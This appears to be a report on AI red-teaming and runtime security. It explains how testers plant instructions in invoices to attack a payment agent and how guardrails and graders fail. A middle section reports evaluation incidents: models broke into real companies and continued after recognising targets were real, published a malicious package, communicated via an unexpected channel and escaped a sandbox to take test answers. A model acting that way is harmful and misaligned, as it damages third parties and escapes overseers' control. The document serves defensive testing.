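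HackerOne gives the client an engagement report. Gautam, who works for HackerOne, writes in *Advancing AI Red Teaming* that the company now classifies each accepted finding by type of weakness and automatically links it to outside risk frameworks. This saves the client's compliance staff from matching them in a spreadsheet. The mapping covers only attacks that produced an accepted finding, so the client still needs a separate record of the attacks that failed. Gautam adds that the mapping is not a regulatory certification and does not guarantee compliance.

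### Whether an "AI penetration test" is an ordinary test under a new name

Kroll conducts every language model assessment as part of a web application penetration test. Combining the two makes sense because a flaw in the web application can expose the model and its data. The service is more than a renamed web application test, since Kroll's testers also attack the model directly. They found prompt injection vulnerabilities in 92% of their AI assessments and rated 80% of those vulnerabilities high or medium risk.

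These are Kroll's own figures, and it inflates the first one to "nearly 100% of models" in its heading, although it counted assessments of whole systems. They are still evidence that the work includes more than a standard web test. But when nearly every assessment finds a prompt injection, finding one is weak evidence that the testers were thorough. It matters more whether they then worked out what the injection could do, as they did with the refund agent.

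Other firms also treat AI testing as additional work. TrustedSec sells a mostly manual *Large Language Model (LLM) Assessment* to fill gaps that a traditional penetration test might leave. KoreLogic sells one test for applications that contain AI components and another for autonomous agents. The agent test covers sandboxing (keeping the agent in an isolated environment) and the security of the agent's tools. The vendor of the invoice agent would need that coverage and might not get it if it chose the application test based on its name.

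Even a single firm can use these names inconsistently. In one answer to clients, Bishop Fox classes attempts to manipulate an AI system's behaviour as AI red teaming, but in another it includes prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model ignore its safety rules) in penetration testing. It advises buyers to ask what a test is designed to evaluate, whatever the proposal calls it.

These firms' descriptions don't prove that anyone sells an unchanged web test as an AI test, but a company doing so would be unlikely to advertise it. Proof would require comparing contracts and reports with the work the testers did. A more plausible worry is that a test covers too little of the AI system. Bishop Fox warns against testing only the chat interface, and the invoice agent might not have one. If the testers attack the vendor's login page but never email the agent an invoice, they have missed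 the main way in. The vendor can reduce this risk by asking for a proposal that specifies the test documents, the number of runs and the permissions the testers will examine.

### Why smart-contract auditors moved into AI

Smart-contract auditors are used to software that moves money, often irreversibly, without a person checking each transfer. AI agents can now start such transfers themselves. In February 2026, an agent known as Lobstar Wilde sent tokens worth up to $450,000 to a stranger on the social network X, according to CertiK. After a crash wiped its memory, the agent wrongly treated a post as a legitimate request. An auditor who checked only the token's code might have found nothing wrong, because the blockchain carried out the transfer the agent had signed.

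Hacken has worked in blockchain security since 2017 and now sells AI audits that usually take three to five weeks. It runs its attacks in isolated copies of the client's system and retests fixes for free. It also offers a "Secured by Hacken" badge, which clients can use to advertise their product's resilience, but Ajayi states in Hacken's methodology that a red-team assessment is not a certification. A customer who sees the badge may assume it covers the current version of the product and every part of it.

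Like Hacken, Halborn and CertiK have published AI security frameworks. OpenZeppelin, another well-known auditor, appears not to have done so, and its service list covers smart contracts, blockchain infrastructure and penetration testing. In its writing on AI, OpenZeppelin has disputed four high-severity labels in EVMBench, a benchmark for AI tools that look for flaws in smart contracts, and warned financial institutions that no settled compliance framework exists for payments by AI agents. Quantstamp's *When AI Meets Blockchain* gives developers security advice but borrows its framework of defences from academic researchers. It tells developers to assume that an attacker may eventually take over a privileged agent, and to limit how much money the agent can withdraw.

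### Threat lists, test procedures and required controls

The word "framework" covers several kinds of document. Testers use lists of threats for ideas about what could go wrong, and test procedures to investigate those possibilities. The company running the system uses a set of required controls to see what protections it should have. The invoice vendor could use all of them, but it could not learn from a list of threats, however long, whether its payment limit works.

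*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) contains a threat list from outside the penetration-testing industry. The list has 19 objectives an attacker might have, 40 techniques for achieving them, 112 more detailed variations and 25 categories of harmful content. The framework covers the whole life of an AI system, placing data poisoning in training and prompt injection in deployed systems. This helps a company decide when to look for each threat, but the list does not include the results an AI system must achieve before release.

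Hacken's methodology is a test procedure. Halborn's *Securing AI Agents in Financial Infrastructure*, published in August 2026, describes nine ways in which an AI agent could endanger a financial institution and seven categories of required controls. Its main recommendation is that an agent should propose a transaction and separate software with fixed rules should decide whether it goes ahead. A successful prompt injection would then produce a bad proposal but could not move money by itself.

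Halborn also sorts agents into four tiers of autonomy. Tier 1 agents can only read information, and Tier 2 agents can take limited, low-risk actions. Tier 3 agents can carry out transactions within set limits, and Tier 4 agents run whole financial workflows with little human involvement. The invoice agent probably belongs in Tier 2 while it only prepares payments. If the buyer removes the clerk's approval for small invoices, the agent moves to Tier 3 and needs transaction limits, real-time monitoring and independent checks. Halborn warns that the tier measures autonomy, not risk, so a company must also assess how much damage the agent could do.

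Human approval may offer less protection than these tiers suggest. In its work for banks and payment providers, Halborn has repeatedly seen approval processes fail when there are too many transactions. A clerk with 400 invoices to approve in a morning may click through them without checking the bank details.

CertiK's framework is much shorter. It recommends giving AI systems only the access they need, masking sensitive information in logs, requiring human approval for irreversible actions and using AI in continuous security monitoring. These principles are sensible, but CertiK does not explain how an auditor should test whether a system follows them. Its AI Auditor product uses AI to check blockchain code, not to audit AI systems.

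None of the three smart-contract auditors clearly separates what a company must do before release from what it must do in operation. Ajayi describes a test at one point in time and recommends continuous monitoring, but doesn't set separate requirements for the monitoring. Halborn lists checks on third-party tools together with spending limits on live payments. CertiK calls for continuous security but doesn't list what should be ready at launch.

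| Framework | Kind | Before release and in operation |
|---|---|---|
| Ajayi, for Hacken | Test procedure | Covers a test at one point in time; recommends monitoring without separate requirements |
| Halborn | Threats and required controls | Sorts controls by threat and level of autonomy; mixes the two periods |
| CertiK | Four principles for controls | Emphasises operation; no separate release requirements |
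| Chang and colleagues, for Cisco | List of threats | Covers threats across the life cycle; sets no pass mark for release |

The lack of a clear division leaves work for the client. For example, the invoice vendor should test Halborn's spending limit before release by trying to exceed it. Once the agent is in use, the vendor also needs to check that nobody has raised the limit or switched it off.

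### How much the frameworks share

Many of these firms rely on the same public sources. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes Top 10 lists of the main risks to language-model applications and AI agents. MITRE ATLAS catalogues the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary guidance to help organisations govern, map, measure and manage AI risks.

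Hacken and HackerOne use all three sources. Halborn links the threats it describes to OWASP and ATLAS, and Bishop Fox names the same two as the usual basis for a credible assessment. Kroll treats the OWASP list for language models as a minimum and adds risks specific to the client's business. CertiK doesn't tie its four principles to any of these sources.

AI security frameworks overlap. For example, Halborn classifies hidden text in an invoice as prompt injection and links it to "Agent Goal Hijack" in the OWASP list for agents, while Cisco places direct prompt injection under an objective called "Goal Hijacking". A shared vocabulary helps a buyer recognise the same weakness in two reports. But adding labels is not evidence that the attack works, and Ajayi says mapping a finding to a framework does not determine its severity.

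References to OWASP's list of risks for language models can mean different editions. Ajayi uses the 2026 edition, while Gautam and Halborn use the 2025 edition. The lists also don't specify how much testing to do. For example, two testers could both say they tested for "excessive agency", which means giving a model more power than its job requires, even if one asked the invoice agent three times to release a payment and the other sent 200 forged invoices and inspected every permission on its account.

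A firm's own framework is most useful when it settles questions that the shared lists leave open. Ajayi, for instance, counts a jailbreak as a security vulnerability only if it crosses an agreed security boundary or enables concrete harm. Halborn uses tiers to link an agent's authority to the controls it needs, but it supports them with experience from client work and offers no measurements of how well they prevent losses. Chang and colleagues at Cisco add finer categories and combine security threats with harmful content. They rate their framework as covering all seven areas in a comparison where no other source fully covers more than one. Cisco chose the areas and gave the scores, so the comparison is not evidence that its framework finds more failures.

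## How an AI system is tested before release

Suppose the vendor of the invoice agent hires outside testers before releasing it. Ajayi's methodology for Hacken (version 1.1, updated 30 October 2026) divides the work into planning, execution, and reporting with follow-up. AISI Japan's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) uses much the same sequence and ends with a plan for improvements.

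### Access, scope and rules

The vendor and the testers first agree on how much the testers may see. In a black-box test, they have only an outsider's access, so to test an agent that processes invoices, they email it invoices and watch what comes back. In a gray-box test, the vendor adds architecture diagrams, test accounts, logs and some source code. In a white-box test, they can also read the agent's prompts, policies and tool settings. A fraudster usually starts with black-box access but may have months to study the agent, while the testers have a few weeks. Extra access partly makes up for the testers' shorter time. For example, a tester who reads in the prompts that the agent skips a check on invoices under €500 can start by testing small invoices.

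The next step is an inventory of the system, which records the versions of the model, prompts and guardrails, the sampling settings (which control how much the output varies), the agent's tools and accounts, and every source of data it reads. Ajayi wants the scope to list the model, the application, the tools, the login system and outside suppliers separately, because a control in one layer may not protect another. For example, the vendor's mail filter may block an attachment containing malware but still deliver a PDF containing a malicious sentence.

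The rules of engagement limit the rate and cost of testing, specify which data and accounts the testers may use, and name emergency contacts and conditions for stopping. For the invoice agent, the rules could require everyone to stop if a test payment appears in the live payment system. Ajayi requires explicit written permission for attacks on live systems, real users or third-party services. The invoice vendor rents its language model, so it should check what the frontier developer allows before the testers start.

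The testers write threat hypotheses, which specify what an attacker controls, how the attacker gets in and what counts as success. For an agent that drafts payments from invoices, one hypothesis might be that a supplier who controls only the text of a PDF can make the agent draft a payment to an account missing from the supplier register. The audit plan also sets the pass and fail thresholds in advance. Otherwise, a vendor that dislikes the result could argue afterwards that a bad draft does no harm because a clerk would have caught it.

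### Keeping the test away from real companies

In the summer of 2026, AI developers disclosed that models had broken into real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Such tests are riskier than a test of an invoice agent, but some of the mistakes were simple, and anyone who tests an agent with access to email or the web could repeat them.

Several of the tests belonged to Irregular, an outside firm that assesses frontier models' hacking skills before release. It uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models were told in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic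 reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model gained unauthorised access to real systems, at three organisations in all.

In four of those runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's web domain. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and broke in, gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it carried on. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. In the last run, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it identified the target as real in its reasoning.

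The earliest incidents happened in April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed them until late July. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains part of the delay. The firm usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, and the logs of a hacking test are full of activity that looks like an attack. The models strayed in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Irregular checked the fictional name when it built the exercise but missed the real domain, which was not widely known.

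Irregular attributes the issue to a single evaluation scenario and says the developers' disclosures do not describe materially separate incidents. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's report, which describes three different scenarios. The break-ins shared a root cause, internet access that should have been off, but a critic quoted by The Record objected that this does not make them one incident.

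Other developers' models also reached real systems during Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models exploited a real website whose domain matched a fictional target, then used credentials it found to operate the site. Meta's model also compromised an outside organisation, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), though ComplexDiscovery noted in August that Meta had not published a full incident report. Google later confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during an Irregular test in May, according to a news report that the programmer Willison (2026) quotes on his weblog.

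Two other cases had different causes. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) deliberately gave models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It named the networks they could attack but did not explain how they were allowed to use the open internet. It identified 19 events outside the test's scope. OpenAI reported that two of these involved its GPT-5.6 Sol model. In one of those two, the model reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view. UK AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

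In the third case, OpenAI's test environment was closed except for a service that let models install software packages. OpenAI's technical report describes agents using this service to communicate with one another, which OpenAI had not expected. The models got out through a previously unknown vulnerability and took test solutions from the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says the models went to extreme lengths to solve the test. A correct network setting would have prevented the Irregular incidents but did not prevent this one.

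Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, then resumed them under new rules set out in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Evaluators should run these tests without internet access by default, and they should verify the configuration before every evaluation. They should first ask the model, under close supervision, to try to escape. They should also confirm that the task is solvable, because agents facing an impossible task often look for another way to complete it. Prompts should state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") because a claim such as "You do not have internet access" may be false. A monitor must be able to end a run that goes outside its permitted scope.

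Irregular disabled the affected evaluation, expanded its manual review of model behaviour and set up a team to challenge the company's security assumptions. It also plans to recheck fictional names before each run, since someone may register a matching domain at any time. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on scope, internet access, monitoring and stop conditions with outside testers. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (a fault in the model's own goals or judgement). By the end of August it blamed both, and said its models had been reckless and may have interpreted evidence to fit what the prompt had told them.

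For the invoice agent, the testers need a copy of the payment software with no connection to a bank. They should also redirect all outgoing email to a mailbox they control, since the agent might email a real supplier to query a bill. If supplier names are obviously made up, the model may detect the test, but a plausible name may belong to a real business. The testers can avoid this by checking the company register and buying the web domains for the names they choose. Ajayi also recommends synthetic data, reversible transactions, and canary secrets, which are fake credentials that reveal a leak if they turn up elsewhere.

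### Planting instructions in invoices

The testers record how the agent handles ordinary invoices and then begin the attacks. They plant instructions in the visible text of a bill, in text that a person would not see, or inside an image. They also vary the language, the apparent sender and the pretext. They leave the vendor's guardrails on because customers will use the agent with them. The 2026 hacking tests ran with some safeguards off to measure what the models could do without them.

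Besides testing the agent with planted text, testers try to read one customer's invoices from another customer's account. They also check whether a malformed bill can send the agent into a loop that runs up costs, and whether a clerk can interrupt the agent halfway through a task.

When an attack seems to work, the testers reproduce it safely and find out how far it goes, which Ajayi calls controlled exploitation. They find the draft payment in the test payment system and compare its bank account with the supplier register. Then they check what else the attacker could reach, such as whether the agent can also add the false account to the register so that the clerk sees nothing unusual. Ajayi separates effects that the testers observed from those they only consider plausible. Here they have observed a draft payment to a false account, but a stolen payment remains only plausible until they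 have evidence that a clerk would approve the draft.

Each attack also needs a negative control, a matching input without the planted instruction. For the invoice test, the control should contain the same false bank account, printed in the normal place. If the agent also drafts payments from the controls, a fraudster does not need prompt injection, because the agent accepts any account number on a bill. The developer would then need to have accounts checked against the register, since a better filter for malicious text would not help.

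### What three successes in 200 show

If the testers plant instructions in 200 invoices and three produce an unauthorised draft, the attack success rate is 3/200, or 1.5%. The 95% exact interval runs from about 0.3% to 4.3%, so the result is compatible with true rates that differ by a factor of 14. Three or more successes would occur in only about 2.5% of such tests if the true rate were 0.3%, and three or fewer would be equally rare if it were 4.3%.

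A fraudster can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 1.5% and 50 attempts, this is 1 − 0.985^50, or about 53%. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of the interval.

| True success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
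|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3% | 14% | 45% |
| 1.5% | 14% | 53% | 95% |
| 4.3% | 36% | 89% | over 99% |

A vendor that describes its agent as "98.5% resistant" gives buyers the wrong impression, because a fraudster can send 50 emails for almost nothing and needs the clerk to approve only one resulting draft.

The average can also hide a much more dangerous attack. Suppose the 200 invoices came from 20 designs, with ten invoices each, and all three successes came from the same design. If that design's true success rate is the observed 30%, a fraudster who sends five such invoices has an 83% chance of at least one success. Ten trials are too few to establish that rate, so the testers should run the design many more times and report its rate separately.

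The comparison with the control invoices can also be statistically weak. If none of 200 controls produces a bad draft, the testers are comparing three failures with zero. Even if the planted text had no effect, all three failures would fall among the attacked invoices about one time in eight. The testers can check whether the text had an effect by rerunning the three invoices where the attack succeeded, along with their controls, perhaps 50 times each.

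### When every attack fails

If none of the 200 attacks works, the vendor may want to report a success rate of zero. The test supports only an upper bound. With a true success rate of *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, because at any higher rate a clean result would be even less likely:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

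The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* the bound is roughly 3/*n*. With 200 attacks it is 1.5%, so a test in which none of the 200 invoices succeeds cannot rule out a success rate that high. At that rate, a fraudster has a 53% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attacks without a success.

Published upper limits may differ slightly from those the formula above gives. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) reports that an AI grader raised no false alarms in 100 correct agent runs. It puts the upper limit on the false alarm rate at 3.6%, while the formula gives 3.0%. The 3.6% comes from a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so 0.025 replaces 0.05 in the formula.

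The bound also helps in planning containment. A model reached a real company in six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. An evaluator who tested the faulty environment with 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing this happen. Checking the network settings would have revealed the open connection immediately, whatever the models did.

Attackers break the formula's main assumption, that future invoices come from the same pool as the tested ones. A fraudster searches for an invoice that works and then sends that one. Suppose one wording in 10,000 fools the agent every time. A random sample of 200 wordings will almost certainly miss it, and the average success rate is only 0.01%, but a fraudster who finds it will succeed on every attempt. If the testers used only typed English invoices, the bound doesn't apply to a scanned bill in German. Testing one invoice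 200 times measures only the agent's response to that invoice.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which attackers easily got past some published defences that had reported a 0% attack success rate, by adapting to them. When a test finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate calculated from it is sound for accidental errors on everyday invoices, provided the sample resembles the customer's real ones, but for deliberate fraud it covers only the attacks the testers thought of.

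### How much depends on the testers

Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition, with $40,000 in prizes, to attack AI agents by planting instructions in material the agents would read. After removing duplicates, they counted 271,588 attempts by 464 people, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent's final reply also gave the user no hint of it.

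A few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because competitors could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause. Real attackers rarely know that much. But a more skilled group with the same information might have done better.

The success rate also depends on which attacks the testers count. Competitors could see the response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted 67,634 attacks. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts and 12.8% of submissions. A vendor could honestly quote either figure, so a buyer should ask which denominator was used.

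*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attack attempts against 22 models. Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%, which suggests that a test of the invoice agent should concentrate on its incoming documents. The organisers also built a smaller set of attacks from the competition, and within ten queries from this set, the success rate per target behaviour approached 100% for most models. If each attempt had an independent 1.5% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed only 14% of the time. An attacker with a good collection of attacks therefore has a large advantage over someone inventing them from scratch.

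These differences make it risky to compare vendors by their attack success rates. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on comparisons of unlike things or on poor measurements. Kroll's 92% for prompt injection, for example, is a share of assessments, so it cannot be compared with a rate of 8.5% per attempt. The rates for two invoice agents are comparable only if testers of similar skill attack both with the same goals, access and number of attempts, and score the results in the same way.

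### Automated scanners and AI graders

Testers usually automate at least some attacks with scanners such as Nvidia's Garak and Microsoft's PyRIT, which send large numbers of attacks to a system and record its responses. Scanners are good at covering known attacks and repeating them after a change. Ajayi treats a scanner's output as a candidate finding until a person confirms that an attacker could reach the weakness, that it matters and that it can be reproduced. He also forbids sending client data to an outside service, which would include a grader hosted by another company, unless the rules of engagement allow it.

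The next step is to decide which attacks succeeded. To detect an unauthorised draft, a short program can compare the account on the draft with the supplier register. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) scores agents this way, using fixed checks on their tool calls and the emails they send. It scores the attack separately from the user's task, because an agent can pay both the right supplier and a fraudster in the same run. It uses an AI model as a grader only when the outcome depends on free text, such as whether an email discloses certain information. The grader sees only that text and answers a yes-or-no question three times, and the majority answer is taken as the result.

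A grader that reads only an agent's final reply can miss an attack completely. Mohammadi inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. For four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, a grader given only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs. It flagged the same share of the correct runs, so it did no better than guessing. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it caught every fault of those four types.

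Graders also make mistakes about harmful text. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four graders with human labels on 596 responses. A classifier built for the purpose caught 97.4% of the responses that people judged harmful (its recall), and people agreed with 83.5% of the responses it flagged (its precision). Three small general-purpose models caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful responses. The same test could therefore produce a high or a low attack success rate depending on the grader.

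Gao suggests multiplying the reported success rate by the grader's precision to remove false alarms, but this works poorly when real successes are rare. His figures imply that the classifier flagged about 16% of harmless responses. If a grader with the same error rates scored the 200 invoice attacks, it would probably catch the three real successes and also flag about 31 of the 197 failures. The reported rate would be about 17%, and multiplying by 0.835 would lower it only to 14%, while the true rate is 1.5%. In a test of this size, a person should read all 34 or so flagged cases and a sample of the others to look for successes the grader missed.

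Some graders are also easy to fool. When Gao put a sentence of refusal in front of harmful text, the three general-purpose models reversed between 39% and 88% of their correct verdicts. The classifier almost never did, though an attack designed with access to its internal workings reversed 21 of 30. An invoice agent might reply that it cannot process a payment but draft it anyway, and a grader that relies on the reply would wrongly record the attack as failed.

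The classifier that Gao tested agreed with people on 90% of those responses, which came from the classifier's own validation set. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) tested the same classifier on responses to several kinds of attack, and its accuracy fell as low as 45% in one group. They collected 6,642 human labels and found that four graders performed close to chance. Using a panel of graders did not solve the problem, because the graders were sometimes almost unanimous and still wrong. The task was harder than ordinary grading because people labelled only responses that another grader had already flagged, which removed most of the obvious refusals. However, flagged responses are the ones that a report would count as successful attacks.

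Other measurements of AI graders are more encouraging. In *VPI-Bench* (2025), a majority vote of AI graders matched human labels on whether the agent had attempted the attacker's task in 98 of 100 logs, and on whether it had completed the task in 95. In *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a program first checked the final state of an Android app, and an AI grader judged only the ambiguous runs. The grader agreed with a human expert on 70 of 76 runs.

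These graders had to say what an agent did, which may be easier than judging how harmful a piece of text is, but graders can be unreliable at this too. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether graders could distinguish agents that had completed a customer's task from agents that only claimed to have. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65, even with a full specification of the task. They tended to treat a long series of actions as evidence of success, whether or not the agent had changed anything. For the invoice agent, the payment record is better evidence than any grader's opinion, and the testers should check a grader against human labels from the same engagement before relying on it for the rest.

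### Report and retest

The report describes each finding in enough detail for the vendor's engineers to reproduce it. For the planted invoices, it would include the versions of the model, prompts and guardrails, the three documents that worked, the number of runs, the results of the controls and the drafts. Ajayi also has testers classify each finding, for example as a security vulnerability, a privacy issue or a reliability problem. Severity depends on factors such as the harm the testers demonstrated, what an attacker needs and whether the damage is reversible. The testers might rate the unauthorised drafts as medium, since the attack rarely works and a clerk still has to approve the payment. A higher rating would be justified if the agent could also change the supplier register.

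The vendor then repairs the agent. Under Ajayi's scheme, the finding starts as "remediation claimed" and becomes "resolved" only after the testers have repeated the original attack and tried ways around the repair. The testers also send ordinary invoices, because an agent that rejected every invoice would pass the security test but be useless. If the vendor decides not to fix the problem, someone with the authority to accept the risk does so in writing and sets a review date.

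An agent that the vendor has not repaired can easily pass a short retest. If the attack still works 1.5% of the time, testers have about a 47% chance of missing it in 50 attempts and about a 5% chance in 200. A repair outside the model is easier to verify. Suppose the vendor changes the payment software to reject any draft to an account missing from the register. The testers can log in with the agent's account and submit such drafts directly, without waiting for the model to make a mistake. They still have to look for ways around the rule, such as adding an account to the register first.

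The vendor can show the final report to buyers, but it is not a certification or a conformity assessment. The report covers only the versions and dates that Ajayi has the testers record, so if the frontier developer updates the model a week after the retest, the vendor has to test the agent again.

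## How AI systems are checked in operation

Test results can go out of date even without a new model version. The invoice vendor may reword the agent's prompt, connect the agent to a second purchasing system or let the agent's account edit supplier records. The documents the agent consults can also change, for example when a buyer uploads a new payment policy. Even if the system stays the same, fraudsters keep learning which invoices get through. Companies therefore need runtime security, meaning controls that limit, record or stop an AI system's behaviour while it is in use, and outside auditors need a way to check those controls.

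### When the supplier changes the model

Suppose the vendor's code requests the language model by a general name, and the frontier developer starts answering those requests with a newer version. Before the agent's release, testers had sent it a PDF stating that a new bank account was already verified, and the old version ignored that claim. The new version accepts it and drafts the payment. An auditor who reviewed only the vendor's code would find no change.

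Newer models are not always harder to attack. Lakera, which sells security software for AI, published a ranking in 2025 in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had a risk score of about 72%, compared with 60% for the older GPT-4o. CalypsoAI, another security vendor, gave GPT-4o 68, GPT-4.1 54 and the later GPT-5 82 on a scale where higher scores are better. Both vendors benefit when companies worry about the security of the models they use. Their scores also compare separately named models, so they are not evidence of how a silent update affects security, but they are a reason to repeat security tests whenever the version changes, even if the supplier presents the change as an improvement.

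The vendor can reduce the risk by requesting a specific version and recording it with every payment. An auditor can then compare the version in the live records with the one in the test report. This only postpones the problem, because suppliers eventually retire old versions.

### Following one payment through the controls

An emailed invoice for €4,800 from a known supplier lists a new bank account. An input filter scans the email and attachment before the model reads them. The filter may miss an instruction planted in the document or block a legitimate invoice. The document may also bypass the filter because the vendor added a second mailbox and forgot to connect the filter to it. An auditor can ask for the filter's version and settings and a list of every route into the agent, then send a harmless test document by each route and check whether it appears in the filter's records.

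An AI agent that reads an invoice and proposes a payment may misread the amount or follow an instruction planted in the invoice. To reconstruct what happened, an auditor needs the prompt, the documents the agent retrieved and the action it proposed. Ajayi tells testers to base their findings on evidence they can observe, such as inputs, outputs and authorisation decisions, and not to require access to a model's private reasoning.

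When an AI agent requests a payment, software outside the model checks whether the agent's account has permission to request it. The check won't stop an improper request if the account still has broad rights that someone gave it for a test. An auditor can read the list of permissions, review which requests the software allowed and refused, and try a forbidden action to see whether the software blocks it.

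Next, a clerk approves or rejects the payment. If the screen shows only the agent's summary, the clerk can't see that the bank account has changed. The auditor can use time stamps to check how long the clerk spent on each payment. A clerk who approved 400 payments in 20 minutes spent an average of three seconds on each. The auditor can also ask the buyer to add a few incorrect payments to a test copy of the queue and count how many the clerk catches.

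After a clerk approves a payment, a tool call sends it to the payment software. The amount or account in the call may differ from what the clerk saw, or a second call after a time-out may pay the same bill twice. The auditor compares the approval record with the payment software's records and the bank statement to detect either fault.

The agent also emails the supplier to confirm the payment. An output filter checks this message for confidential information, such as another supplier's bank details. A filter that covers the vendor's chat window but not its outgoing email would miss such a leak. The auditor can inspect the filter's settings and read a sample of the messages it blocked and those it let through.

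Every step should leave an entry in the log. Ajayi asks for identifiers that link the entries for one request across systems, and for testers to collect as little personal data as possible. Logs can be incomplete, and an engineer with permission to edit them can delete the record of a mistake. An auditor who picks payments only from the log will miss any that it omits, so the auditor has to pick part of the sample from the bank statement and trace those payments back to the log.

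Alerts notify staff of unusual events, such as five changed bank accounts in an hour, but they are useless if they go to a mailbox that nobody reads. The auditor should therefore trace some alerts to the person who dealt with them and measure how long that took.

Finally, staff need a way to shut the agent down. Ajayi lists kill-switch failure as a weakness to test for. For example, the agent might stop reading email while payments already in the queue still go out. The best evidence comes from a drill in which the auditor records when staff pressed the switch and when the last payment left.

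### Fixed rules and AI guardrails

An auditor can test some of these controls like ordinary software. Suppose the payment software requires a second approval for any payment over €5,000. The auditor tries €5,000.00 and €5,000.01, then the same amounts in dollars, then two payments of €2,600 to one supplier on the same day. If the software treats the split payment as two small ones, the vendor has to add a rule. The results hold until someone changes the code, the settings or the data the control relies on.

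Guardrails are filters or rules outside the model that check its inputs, outputs or actions, and many of them are themselves AI models. An AI guardrail can recognise a planted instruction even if nobody listed its wording in advance, which a fixed rule usually cannot. But it will also miss some attacks and flag some harmless inputs. The auditor has to measure both error rates, and do so again when the guardrail's model changes.

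*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two approaches. The researchers built an AI attacker that revised its attempts after each response, and used it to make more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code, which checked responses before delivering them, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

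The task probably favoured the filter, because the researchers had chosen the secrets in advance and code can search for known text. A fixed rule that detects when an email reveals a supplier's financial trouble would be much harder to write. For the invoice agent, this suggests using fixed rules for payments and changes to bank details, and AI guardrails for free text.

### How often AI guardrails err

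*SkillHarm* (2026) used 200 recorded agent runs to measure the two kinds of error in general-purpose models prompted to act as guardrails. At each step, the guardrail received the user's task, the agent's files and the earlier steps, and decided whether to allow the next action. The runs covered two types of attack, so each cell in the table gives two figures.

| Model used as guardrail | Successful attacks it missed | Other runs it blocked |
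|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4% and 12% | 42% and 40% |
| Sonnet 5 | 36% and 44% | 26% and 14% |

Suppose the invoice buyer receives 1,000 invoices in a week, and 10 of them contain an attack that would succeed. At the first figure in each cell, GPT-5.6 Terra would stop nine or ten of the attacks and about 416 legitimate invoices. Sonnet 5 would stop six attacks and about 257 legitimate invoices. A clerk checking the invoices stopped by GPT-5.6 Terra would find roughly one attack in every 44, and might soon start releasing invoices without checking them.

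Some of the false alarms in this experiment may have blocked runs that contained a failed attack, because *SkillHarm* counts every run without a successful attack as normal.

A guardrail that checks every step also has many chances to interrupt legitimate work. If a run has ten steps and the errors are independent, a false alarm rate of 5.3% per step would stop 42% of runs. An auditor who sees a low rate in a vendor's report should therefore ask whether it applies to a single step or a whole task.

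Results on single prompts can be much better. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested fast models that reach a decision in one pass. Every model with at least four billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training) correctly allowed all 125 harmless prompts, including 50 that looked like attacks because they contained security terms. The 95% interval for the false alarm rate runs from 0 to 2.9%, so a guardrail using one of these models could still block up to 29 of every 1,000 honest invoices.

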